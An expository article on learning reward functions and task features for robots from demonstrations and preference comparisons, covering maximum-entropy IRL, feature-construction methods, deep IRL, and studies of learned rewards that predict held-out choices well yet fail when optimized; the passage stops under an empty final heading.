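# Learning Task Features for Robot Reward Functions from Raw State, and Combining Them into a Reward

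## Rewards, features and raw state

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a robot learns its goal from people instead of having it programmed. A person demonstrates the task, pushes the robot's arm when it goes wrong, or picks the better of two attempts. An algorithm turns that evidence into a *reward function*, which gives every possible motion a score, and the robot then searches for the motion with the highest score.

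To score motions as the person would, the algorithm needs the features of the task that matter and their relative weights. In early work, engineers listed the features by hand and the algorithm learned only the weights from data. Many newer methods learn both at once from raw state, the unprocessed numbers that describe the robot and its surroundings. But with little data, a flexible model can learn a score that fits everything the person did but depends on things unrelated to what the person wanted.

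### A cup and a laptop

A robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, and a person wants the cup to go around a laptop that is in the way. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) used this scene in experiments with a seven-joint arm in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, and Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) open *Robots That Know What to Ask* with it. The example is small enough to work through with pencil and paper.

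The *state* is the set of numbers that describe the robot and the scene at one moment. In the 2022 experiments, it consisted of 27 position coordinates, for the arm's joints and the objects, plus the orientation of the hand. The *raw state* is the state before any processing. A *trajectory*, written τ, is the sequence of states the arm passes through.

None of these numbers by itself measures how near the cup is to the laptop. A *feature* does: it is a function that maps a state or a trajectory to one number measuring one aspect of the task. Bobu and colleagues defined closeness to the laptop as

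φ(s) = max(0.3 − d, 0)

where d is the horizontal distance in metres between the robot's hand and the laptop. Directly above the laptop the feature equals 0.3, ten centimetres to the side it equals 0.2, and from thirty centimetres outwards it is zero. The formula uses four coordinates and ignores the rest of the state. Other features in the same experiments measured the height of the hand above the table and the tilt of the cup. The full set of features under a reward is its *representation*.

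Adding up a feature over all the states of a trajectory gives a total, Φ(τ). A *feature weight*, θ, sets how much that total counts and in which direction. The *linear reward* multiplies each total by its weight and adds the results:

R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + … + θₖΦₖ(τ)

A negative weight on closeness lowers the reward for every moment spent near the laptop. Some papers minimize a cost instead of maximizing a reward, which flips the signs. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses the linear form to model taxi drivers. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses almost the same form for a robot arm.

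### Two models of human choice

Someone who cares about the laptop may still carry the cup over it now and then, because the arm is awkward to steer. If a learning algorithm assumed perfect behavior, one such mistake would rule out the true reward. Most methods therefore assume that people are more likely to produce better trajectories but occasionally produce bad ones.

For a *demonstration*, a trajectory that the person provides as an example of the task done well, the usual assumption is the *Boltzmann model*. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

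P(τ | θ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Σ exp(β R(τ′))

The sum runs over every trajectory τ′ the person could have chosen. The number β measures how consistently the person acts on the reward. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows the best one gets nearly all the probability. Only the product of β and the weights affects the prediction, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves it unchanged (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*). Methods resolve this ambiguity by fixing β at 1 or fixing the overall size of the weights.

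A *preference query* asks the person which of two trajectories is better. Here the standard tool is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the original form, in which each item has a positive strength p and item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Putting p = exp(R) turns strengths into rewards:

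P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1, so one reward function can predict both demonstrations and comparisons. The prediction depends only on the difference in reward, much as Elo predicts a chess result from the difference between two players' ratings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the formula to pairs of video clips one or two seconds long in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They rescaled the learned reward to an average of zero because comparisons don't determine its overall level. They also assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random, because people press the wrong button at a constant rate however obvious the right answer is.

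The Boltzmann model is known to mishandle similar options. If two equally good routes lead left and right, it gives each a probability of one half. Adding two near copies of the right-hand route lowers the probability of going left to a quarter, though the person's real choice has not changed. *LESS is More* (2020) describes this case and proposes a corrected model that accounts for similarity between options. The 2026 robot studies named above still start from the uncorrected Boltzmann model, so their predictions depend to some degree on which alternatives the sum includes.

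### Learning the weights

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from behavior, usually demonstrations. Most later work builds on maximum-entropy IRL, from the 2008 taxi paper. Ziebart and colleagues started from the older idea that the learner's behavior should have the same average feature totals as the demonstrations. Many mixtures of paths satisfy that condition, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the feature totals require. In a deterministic world, that mixture is the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

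Fitting the weights then means making the observed demonstrations as probable as possible. With a linear reward, the average log-probability of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = average of θ · Φ(τ) over the demonstrations − log Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · Φ(τ′))

The derivative of the first term with respect to θ is the average of the demonstrated feature totals. The derivative of log Z(θ) is Σ Φ(τ′) exp(θ · Φ(τ′)) / Z(θ). But exp(θ · Φ(τ′)) / Z(θ) is exactly the model's probability for τ′, so this sum is the feature total that the model expects. The gradient is therefore

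∇L(θ) = demonstrated feature totals − expected feature totals

The algorithm compares what the current weights predict with what the person did, and changes each weight by a small multiple of the difference. If the person's cup spends less time near the laptop than the model predicts, the weight on closeness goes down. Learning stops when the predictions match what the person did.

Comparisons give the same kind of update. When the person prefers A to B, the gradient of the log-probability is (1 − P)(Φ(A) − Φ(B)), where P is the probability the model assigned to that answer. The weights therefore change very little when P is close to 1.

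The expected totals take the most computation because they involve every possible trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues could compute them on a road network with a recursion. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so robot studies use a sample of trajectories. In 2020, Bobu and colleagues used a fixed set of 1,500, made by optimizing trajectories for random reward weights. The 2022 experiments drew new samples as the reward changed, from trajectories with high reward under the current estimate.

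### Different rewards, same choices

Suppose the arm has only two paths. Path A goes round the laptop and has closeness 0 and length 3. Path B goes over it and has closeness 2 and length 2. The person dislikes closeness and length equally, so the true weights are (−1, −1). Then R(A) = −3 and R(B) = −4, and the person chooses A with probability

exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−4)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73

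A reward that has nothing to do with laptops can give the same probability. Its single feature is curvature, which is 1 for path A and 0 for path B, and its weight is 1. The difference in reward is again 1, so the probability of A is again 0.73. More demonstrations in this scene would not separate the two rewards. Bobu and colleagues mention this alternative, noting that after one demonstration, the person may just like curved trajectories.

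If the laptop is removed, the two rewards give different probabilities for the detour. Closeness is now zero on both paths, so R(A) is still −3, R(B) rises to −2, and the person takes the detour only 27% of the time. The curvature reward still gives 0.73, so a robot trained on it would keep steering around an empty patch of table.

The problem remains even with the right features. With two paths, the data determine only the difference R(A) − R(B), which equals the length weight minus twice the closeness weight. Any pair of weights that makes this difference 1 fits the data perfectly. If the gradient method starts from zero weights, the model predicts an even split between the paths, with expected closeness 1 and length 2.5. The demonstrations average 0.54 and 2.73, so the gradient for the closeness and length weights is (−0.46, +0.23). Every later step lies along the same line, and learning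 stops near (−0.4, +0.2), which puts a positive weight on length.

| Reward | Chance of path A, laptop present | Chance of path A, laptop removed |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness −1, length −1 (the person's) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Curvature +1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Closeness −0.4, length +0.2 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The problem in the last row can be solved by adding a second scene that differs from the first in a way that separates the effects of the two unknown weights. In demonstrations on the empty table, the person chooses the short path 73% of the time, so the length weight must be −1. Given that weight, the demonstrations in the first scene imply that the closeness weight must also be −1.

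The ambiguity is a general fact about behavior as evidence. If the only demand is that the demonstrations be optimal, a reward of zero everywhere passes, as Ziebart and colleagues observed. The Boltzmann model is stricter but still leaves a large family of answers. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the exact result, which goes back to work in econometrics by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Take any function h of the state and change the reward for action a in state s to

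r(s, a) + h(s) − γ E[h(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on future reward. The added terms cancel from one step to the next, so behavior stays the same, and no amount of data from that behavior can reveal h. Doing better takes extra structure, for instance a restriction on the form of the reward. A short list of features is such a restriction.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which differences between rewards each kind of data leaves unresolved, and which of them a given use can tolerate. For most kinds of data, the remaining ambiguity does no harm if the robot only has to act optimally in the environment where it learned. But when the reward may depend on the next state, and the way actions lead to new states changes between training and use, the learned reward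 can take almost any value wherever the change occurs. These theorems assume unlimited data and people who follow the choice model exactly. A household robot gets perhaps ten demonstrations, from someone who follows no formula, so it can determine the reward less well than the theorems describe.

### What hand-made features buy, and how they fail

A hand-made feature set settles most of these ambiguities before the first demonstration. If the list holds only closeness and length, the curvature reward is not a candidate. In the taxi study, Pittsburgh's road network had over 300,000 segments, but Ziebart and colleagues described each route with 22 counts, such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns. They therefore had to learn 22 weights instead of a value for every segment. From about 1,850 training trips, their model predicted routes that shared 78.8% of their distance with the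 ones drivers took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. Their bound on sampling error also grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so a moderately long list needs little extra data.

The saving can be larger on a robot arm. In the 2020 experiments, 12 people guided an arm holding a coffee cup from a shelf down to a table, across a laptop. The robot had three features: efficiency of motion, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. For the laptop task, Bobu and colleagues show one person's demonstration that was enough to put high probability on the correct weights. The conditions made this easier, since the experimenters told people which one feature to attend to and the algorithm chose from a short list of candidate weights. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) argued for replacing hand-made features with neural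 networks, but credited them with generalizing better than a direct map from state to reward and with letting a reward be reused across scenarios that share the same features.

This depends on the list of features being complete. If we remove closeness from the worked example and leave only length, the person still goes round the laptop 73% of the time, and the only weight that reproduces this is +1 on length. The algorithm fits the data perfectly, but the reward it learns favors long paths.

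The same thing happened on a real arm. A *correction* is a person's intervention, such as a push, that changes what the robot is doing, and the usual algorithm shifts the weights according to how the push changed the features. In one of the 2020 demonstrations, the person pushed to keep the cup upright, but the robot's only feature was distance from the table. The algorithm treated the pushes as corrections to that distance, so the weight on it fluctuated and the arm began to oscillate. To address this, the researchers estimated β from each push. If a push is a very inefficient way of changing the known features, β is low and the algorithm largely ignores the push. This keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, but it still does not learn to keep the cup level. The researchers also warn that the check weakens as the feature set grows, because a rich set can explain almost any push fairly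 well.

Travel research faces the same limit. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of route and activity choice, notes that when the state leaves something out, the learned reward can end up encoding people's beliefs or the constraints they were under. A list can also include irrelevant features or ones at the wrong level of abstraction, such as distance to the laptop when the owner means all electronics, as the 2026 work on representation editing points out. No designer can foresee every household, so a fixed list will eventually be wrong for someone.

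### Why raw state does not settle it

The obvious alternative to a list of features is to learn the reward directly from raw state. *Deep IRL* trains a neural network to map raw state to reward, forming its own features from the data. The raw state includes the positions of the hand and the laptop, so the network can learn to use the distance between them, but it can also learn to use almost anything else. If the laptop was in the same place in every demonstration, then distance to the laptop, distance to that spot on the table and the angle of the elbow all rose and fell together, and the network can fit the data well using any of them. A *spurious feature* is an aspect of the data that correlates with the person's choices in training but isn't what the person cares about.

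The worked example needed two scenes to determine two weights. A network with 27 inputs and two layers of 128 units, the size that Bobu and colleagues trained for comparison in 2022, has about 20,000 adjustable parameters. It does not need 20,000 scenes, because training methods favor some parameter settings over others, but this preference does not steer the network towards features involving laptops. The researchers had this problem even when they taught one feature at a time with *feature traces*, in which a person moves the arm so that a single feature steadily decreases. Training on positions and orientations together was "surprisingly difficult" because of spurious correlations, and they reported results for one or the other.

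More data helps only if it breaks the correlations, and demonstrations often don't. Merker and colleagues describe a person who concentrates on keeping the cup upright while its distance from the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The demonstrations look the same whether the person doesn't care about the distance or can't attend to everything at once.

Two questions therefore apply to any method that learns its features. The first is whether the features *transfer*, meaning they still measure the right thing for a task, scene or person that played no part in learning them. High accuracy on more demonstrations from the same table does not establish this, as the curvature reward shows. The second is whether a person can *inspect* them. Someone who reads "curvature, weight +1" can object before the robot moves, without testing in a second scene. A person cannot read twenty thousand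 network parameters this way, and a learned feature labelled "closeness to laptop" may still compute something else.

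## Learning features and weights together from demonstrations or comparisons

An engineer who doesn't know the right features may still be able to list simple conditions from which to build them. For example, the engineer can easily write down "the hand is within 30 centimetres of the laptop" and "the cup is full" without foreseeing that the owner minds the hand being near the laptop only when the cup is full. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents an algorithm that starts with a large collection of such yes-or-no conditions, called *component features*. It learns from demonstrations which components to combine into features and how much weight to give each feature.

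Every feature it builds is a *logical conjunction*, a list of conditions, some possibly negated, that must all hold. For example, "near the laptop and cup full" has two components, and equals 1 in states where both hold and 0 in all others.

### Alternating between reward and features

The algorithm, FIRL, needs a task with finitely many states and a model of how each action changes the state. It starts with no features, so all states belong to one group, and then repeats two steps.

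It begins each round by looking for a reward that explains the demonstrations. Every state gets its own reward value, and the current features do not restrict these values. The firm requirement is that in each demonstrated state, the action the person took must lead to the highest long-run reward. Many rewards meet it, so the algorithm picks the one that the current features come closest to expressing. In outline, it minimizes

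Σ (R(s) − R̄(s))²

where the sum runs over all states and R̄(s) is the average reward of the group that contains s. Ordinary IRL can only reweight the features it has. Here the reward can depart from them, and the states where it does so show where the features are inadequate.

The algorithm then fits new features to that reward by building a *regression tree*, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that sorts states into groups with similar reward. Each question tests one component feature, and each final group becomes a new feature, defined by the conjunction of answers that leads to it. The algorithm stops splitting a branch once all its states can be given their average reward without making the demonstrations suboptimal, which keeps the tree small. The next round starts from these groups.

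Suppose a person carries full cups around the laptop and empty cups straight over it. In the first round, the reward for being near the laptop with a full cup has to drop to explain the detours. The tree splits states by whether the hand is near the laptop, then splits the near states by whether the cup is full. That gives three groups: far away, near with an empty cup, and near with a full cup. In the second round, a reward that is constant within each group already explains the demonstrations, so the features stop changing. If the person had also kept away from the table's edge, the reward would have varied within the "far away" group and the tree would have split it.

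Levine and colleagues point out that because the features consist of named conditions, a user can move the reward to any environment where those conditions have a meaning. A reward based on "within 30 centimetres of the laptop" still works on another table, unlike one tied to particular cells of a map.

### Results on a simulated highway

Besides grid worlds, the 2010 tests used a driving simulator with two artificial experts. Both drove fast, but the "lawful" driver avoided speeding in the right lane and the "outlaw" avoided speeding near police cars. Many of the components were irrelevant to both rules.

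Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with maximum margin planning, which learns a linear reward on the components as given, and with a boosted version, published by Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues in 2007, that also constructs features. The boosted version fits a linear reward, finds the best path under it, and trains a classifier, here a decision tree, to distinguish the states on that path from those on the demonstrated one. The classifier's output becomes a new feature, and the process repeats. The method has no step for discarding irrelevant components, so Levine and colleagues also tried starting it from a single component they knew to be relevant, an indicator for driving at the lowest speed.

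| Policy, "lawful" task | Actions that differ from the expert's | Distance from the expert's average features | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| Boosting, started from speed | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Boosting | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Linear reward | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

FIRL still picked a different action from the expert more than a fifth of the time, but its feature averages were by far the closest to the expert's. On the outlaw task, it reached an average speed of 2.376 against the expert's 2.375. The learned policies were also compared with the expert's in videos on a stretch of highway not used in training. The boosted policy that started from speed matched the lawful expert's average speed exactly, but the videos showed it sometimes speeding in the right lane, the one thing the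 expert avoided.

The researchers who ran this comparison also invented the winning method and chose the settings for boosting, though they tried a variety of settings. The experts were computer programs that acted optimally, as FIRL assumes.

### Noisy experts and simpler lists

People do not act optimally, and a year later the same group showed what this does to FIRL. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), they replaced the tree with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method for fitting a smooth function without fixing its formula in advance. It assumes that similar states have similar rewards and learns from the demonstrations what counts as similar. For two states with feature values x and y, the similarity is

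k(x, y) = β exp(−½ Σ λᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

where β here sets the overall variation in reward and λᵢ is the relevance of feature i. Take two states that differ by three units in the angle of the elbow and in nothing else, with β = 1. If the elbow's relevance is zero, their similarity is 1 and they must have the same reward. If it is 1, their similarity falls to about 0.01 and their rewards are almost unrelated. The algorithm chooses the rewards and relevances together. It weighs how probable they make the demonstrations, under the maximum-entropy model, against a preference for simple functions with few relevant features.

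One test was a grid of 32 by 32 cells scattered with colored objects. The true reward was positive in cells that were both within three cells of one color and within two cells of another, negative in cells near only the first color, and zero elsewhere. All other colors were distractors. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian process consistently learned a reward as good as the true one. FIRL did worse, probably because the demonstrations contained mistakes. It had to find a reward under which every mistake was the best possible action, and the example reward that Levine and colleagues show is overly complex.

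They then tested each learned reward in four new random environments. On the highway, the Gaussian process did only modestly better than older methods in the training environment, but much better in the new ones. The older methods had learned rewards that worked on the training road for the wrong reasons, which became clear only on the new roads. The Gaussian process also did better when people demonstrated the driving. Levine and colleagues note that they deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and they expect simpler methods to do about as well when good features are already known.

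The Gaussian process gives a relevance score for each feature but no formula for the reward. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to conjunctions while still allowing for mistakes in the demonstrations. They put a probability distribution over lists of any number of conjunctions, favoring lists that use few components. Their algorithm randomly changes the list, for example by adding or negating a component, and tends to keep changes that explain the demonstrations better.

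It also removes a restriction of the tree. A tree puts each state in exactly one group, so two independent considerations require four groups, one for each combination, and ten considerations could require 1,024. If features can overlap, ten are enough. On the colored grid, FIRL produced 21 features and Choi and Kim's method produced four:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Within 3 cells of color 1 and within 2 of color 2 | 8.61 |
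| Within 3 cells of color 1 and not within 2 of color 2 | −11.53 |
| The same as the previous row, and within 9 cells of color 3 | −7.29 |
| Not within 9 cells of color 3 | 0.51 |

The first two lines recover the true rule. The other two are spurious, because color 3 has no effect on the true reward. In a scene without color 3, the penalty for being near color 1 alone would be −11.53 instead of −18.82, before the small bonus in the last row. A reader can spot the two spurious lines in the list and delete them. The errors had little effect on performance in Choi and Kim's own tests, where the method beat FIRL across ten training grids and ten new grids for each. It matched the Gaussian process when the demonstrations were optimal and beat it when a fifth of the actions followed a random rule, but did slightly worse than the Gaussian process on the highway.

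### Neural networks in place of the list

All these methods still need someone to supply the components. Deep IRL, which Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner describe in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removes that need by replacing both the features and the weights of the linear formula with a neural network.

Training uses the maximum-entropy gradient with one extra factor. The probability of the demonstrations depends on the network's parameters θ only through the reward of each state, so by the chain rule

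∇L(θ) = Σ (visits in the demonstrations − expected visits) × ∂R(s)/∂θ

where the sum again runs over states. The difference in brackets says whether the reward of state s should rise or fall. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing derivatives in a network, turns that into a change in every parameter. With a linear reward, ∂R(s)/∂θ is just the feature vector φ(s), and the formula reduces to demonstrated minus expected feature totals.

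The network learned rewards as well as the best existing methods on standard benchmarks, and better than them on one where the reward varied sharply from place to place. The basic network processed each location separately and still relied on precomputed spatial features. A version with wider convolutions, which combine information from neighboring locations, could work from raw input. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024) still uses this design, training one block of convolutions to extract features and another to combine them with the vessel's motion into a map of rewards.

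The outputs of the first block are features in that the reward is computed from them, but nothing in the training makes any of them measure a single aspect of the task. If a linear layer computes the reward from them, one can mix the features and adjust the weights so that the reward stays exactly the same. Separate features for distance to the laptop and height therefore fit the demonstrations no better than mixtures that give the same reward.

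### Estimating the gradient from samples

To compute the expected visits, the algorithm has to solve the whole planning problem again after every change to the reward. This is impractical for a robot arm, so *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn et al., 2016) estimates the expectation from sampled trajectories.

The samples come from the robot's current policy, its rule for choosing actions, which produces some trajectories more often than the Boltzmann model would. To correct for this, each sample gets the weight

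w(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / q(τ)

where q(τ) is the probability that the policy produces τ. The gradient is then the average of ∂R/∂θ over the demonstrations minus its weighted average over the samples.

The laptop example shows how the correction works. The detour around the laptop had reward −3, the direct path over it had reward −4, and the correct probability of the detour was 0.73. Suppose the policy takes the detour 90% of the time, and ten samples contain nine detours and one direct path. Each detour has weight exp(−3)/0.9 ≈ 0.055, and the direct path has weight exp(−4)/0.1 ≈ 0.183. The detours' share of the total weight is 0.498/0.681 ≈ 0.73, which matches the correct probability. But if all ten samples happen to be detours, the estimate is 1 under any weighting, because there is no direct path in the sample to weight.

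The samples therefore have to cover the trajectories that the current reward favors, which change as the reward changes. Guided cost learning alternates between improving the policy under the current reward and updating the reward with samples from that policy. For a fixed reward, its policy-search method produces trajectories in nearly the right proportions, as a University of Toronto lecture explains, so the importance weights stay moderate.

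*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) criticizes guided cost learning for features that nobody can interpret and that generalize poorly across scenarios, though it is arguing for a rival method. The poor generalization may come partly from the training objective rather than the network. *BC-IRL* (2023) changes the objective, adjusting the reward so that a policy trained on it reproduces the demonstrations. In difficult generalization tests, its success rate was more than twice that of the IRL methods it was compared with.

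### One learned feature from comparisons

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, kept a short hand-made list and had a network learn what it left out. Their task was a simulated road on which another car changes lanes. The reward had four hand-made features (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions) plus one feature computed by a small network:

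r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w₄φ₄(s) + w₅φₙₙ(s)

The network took the car's sideways position, heading, speed, and distance to the other car as input. It had one layer of 100 units, with about 600 adjustable parameters.

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 preference queries. For each query, the algorithm picked two different sets of weights for the hand-made features, both plausible given the earlier answers, and showed the best trajectory for each. Earlier methods chose queries purely for the information they would yield, which could produce questions such as whether a driver preferred repeated crashes or driving off the road backwards. The researchers wanted realistic options in order to find finer differences in taste.

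After the queries, they trained the network and all five weights on the first 70 answers, using the Bradley-Terry model. They repeated the training 40 times from different starting points and kept the five networks that best predicted the other 30 answers. They then tested on another 75 queries, which were the same for everyone.

Adding the learned feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-made features already predicted best. With the hand-made features alone, the best trajectories were almost identical for nearly all drivers. Adding the learned feature made them vary from driver to driver, and they stayed on the road and avoided collisions for everyone except the driver whose predictions had not improved.

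The study provides limited evidence about transfer because the other car followed the same path in every query, including the test queries. It therefore measured prediction on new trajectories in a familiar scene. The evidence for personal driving styles is a visual comparison of plotted paths, and a difference between two drivers' paths could reflect their preferences or chance variation from training on 70 answers.

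The researchers inspected the learned feature by varying one or two inputs and plotting the output. For one driver, the output peaked when the car pointed straight down the road. It was lower close to the other car and off the road, and highest just to the other car's left. The feature combined much of what the hand-made features already measured with something new. The plot was also symmetric between being ahead of and behind the other car, because the network's input was only the distance. When the researchers added an input that distinguished the two cases, the feature favored being ahead, though this didn't happen for every driver. So an apparent preference in a plot of a learned feature can come from a limit of its inputs.

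### What goes in and what comes out

| Method | What people supply in advance | What a person can read afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting (2007) | Starting features | Weights and a series of decision trees |
| FIRL (2010) | Yes-or-no components, finite states, optimal demonstrations | One tree, with a reward for each branch |
| Gaussian process (Levine and colleagues, 2011) | Candidate features, finite states | A relevance score for each feature |
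| Choi and Kim (2013) | Yes-or-no components, finite states | A list of conjunctions with weights |
| Deep IRL | A network design, states that a planner can enumerate | The reward of any given state |
| *Guided Cost Learning* | A network design, a way to run the policy and collect samples | The reward of any given trajectory |
| Katz and colleagues (2021) | Four features, a choice of network inputs | Five weights, and plots of one feature |

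Methods that need more specified in advance tend to produce rewards that are easier for people to read. Much of their ability to transfer also comes from the predefined components, since each measures something that keeps its meaning in a new scene. However, FIRL can combine a component such as "near the laptop" with other conditions, but it cannot discover the concept of a laptop itself. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) continues the work on readable rewards by selecting relevant state features automatically, on the grounds that people can neither inspect nor correct a neural-network reward.

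All seven methods use input meant to teach the whole reward, so the person only has to perform the task or pick the better attempt, without knowing what a feature is or being able to name the ones that matter. This input also shows how features interact. Someone teaching "speed" and "distance to police" separately might never mention that speed matters only near the police, but a few minutes of their driving would show it.

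Demonstrations and comparisons give little information about any single feature. An answer to a preference query carries at most one bit, so Katz and colleagues had at most 70 bits per driver to fit about 600 parameters. Each answer identifies the preferred trajectory but not whether the lane, the speed or the other car decided the choice. Deep IRL also learns the features and their combination together, which is the difficulty Bobu and colleagues set out to avoid. A mistake in either can therefore hide a mistake in the other.

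Features learned this way are also specific to one reward. FIRL separates states only where the demonstrator's reward requires it. Demonstrations from the lawful driver should lead it to build features from speed and lane, but not from the distance to a police car. Reweighting those features would not produce the outlaw's reward, so the robot would have to start again from the components with new demonstrations.

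## Learned rewards that pass tests and fail when a robot optimizes them

Katz and colleagues had only 70 training answers per driver, so a flaw in one of their learned rewards could come from too little data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested whether plenty of data solves the problem. They trained a neural network on 52,326 comparisons, all answered correctly, and it predicted new answers with more than 90% accuracy. Robots that maximized the learned rewards still did much worse than robots that maximized the true ones. The researchers call this *reward misidentification*, meaning that a learned reward predicts held-out choices well but produces bad behavior when a robot optimizes it.

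### Fifty thousand comparisons

The experiment used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each simulator has a *ground-truth reward*, which the experimenters can compare with the learned reward. In Reacher, for example, the true reward is minus the distance to the target, minus a penalty for large motor torques.

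Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward and collected 324 trajectories from it, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. The trajectories ranged from excellent to useless. They used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each of the 52,326 possible pairs, then trained a network with layers of 128 and 64 units to learn a reward from these labels, using the Bradley-Terry model. They tested the network on 1,770 pairs made from 60 other trajectories.

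The last step was reinforcement learning, which searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. It ran for a million steps on the learned reward and, for comparison, a million on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
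| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

A policy can also fail because the search went badly, so the researchers used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. In Feeding, the learned reward gave these policies 277 and 124 points, respectively, while the true reward gave them −27 and 129. The search had therefore found a policy that scored well on the learned reward, and the reward was at fault, as in the other two tasks. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the reward learned from the full dataset scored the better policy higher, so the search was at fault. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

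These success rates don't show how common the problem is, because Tien and colleagues picked tasks that exhibit it. Each rate is an average over three training runs. More data helped in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In Itch Scratching, success never rose above 1.3%.

The 52,326 pairs also gave the network less to learn from than their number suggests. The answers were all consistent, so together they amount to one ranking of 324 trajectories, which takes about 2,240 bits to write down. The network saw only the states in those trajectories, however many pairs the researchers formed.

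### Behind the patient's head

In the Feeding failure, let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, in centimetres, with negative values behind it. If we ignore the other parts of the task, the true reward is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth, but the learned reward behaved more like −d.

| Position of the spoon | d | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | 20 | −20 | −20 |
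| 5 cm in front | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | −20 | +20 |

The two rewards have the same total on any trajectory that stays in front of the face, so comparing such trajectories cannot distinguish them, just as more demonstrations could not distinguish closeness from curvature in the laptop example. But a robot that maximizes −d keeps going past the mouth and behind the head.

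In the actual data, some trajectories went behind the head, but most approached from the front. The network used the right input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, but learned the wrong function of it.

### Averages and maxima

Held-out accuracy is an average over comparisons from the same source as the training data. If 2% of them depend on what happens behind the head, a reward that gets all of those wrong can still score 98%. The Feeding reward got about 42 of its 1,770 test pairs wrong, and we can't tell from its accuracy whether those errors were harmless.

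A learned reward equals the true reward plus an error. Reinforcement learning looks for the trajectories with the highest learned reward, so it favors those where the error is large and positive instead of averaging over errors. Training has already removed most large errors from the states in the data, so the ones that remain tend to be outside the data, and the search moves the robot towards them.

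Even a tiny error in a learned reward can cause this failure. In the Reacher data, fast-moving states had slightly higher reward on average, so the network learned a small positive weight on joint speed. If, for illustration, each unit of speed added 0.05 to the reward and speeds in the data stayed below 5, the error would be less than 0.25 per state and would rarely change which trajectory wins a comparison. At a speed of 100, the error would be 5 per state, which could easily outweigh the reward for reaching the target. The trained robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could, although the same reward correctly ranked a folded, motionless arm below one that reached the target.

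To measure this shift, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish states and actions in the preference data from those the robot produced later. They used its output to estimate the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Large shifts often went with failure, but not always. In Feeding, removing irrelevant inputs raised the estimate from 4.7 to 7.0 with little or no loss in performance. They also tried changing the reward to penalize the robot for leaving the training data. The robots did even worse, apparently because they could exploit the classifier's errors.

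*Event2Reward* (2026) reports a less direct example of the same gap. One of its models, trained on preferences, ranked successful trajectories above failed ones in about 96% of held-out pairs, but reinforcement learning on four tasks reached an average score of 19.4%, compared with 36.7% for a version trained on progress relations. The reward came from a separate output that estimated progress at each step, not from the part of the model that ranked trajectories, and training on preferences did not make that output good enough.

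### What made the rewards worse

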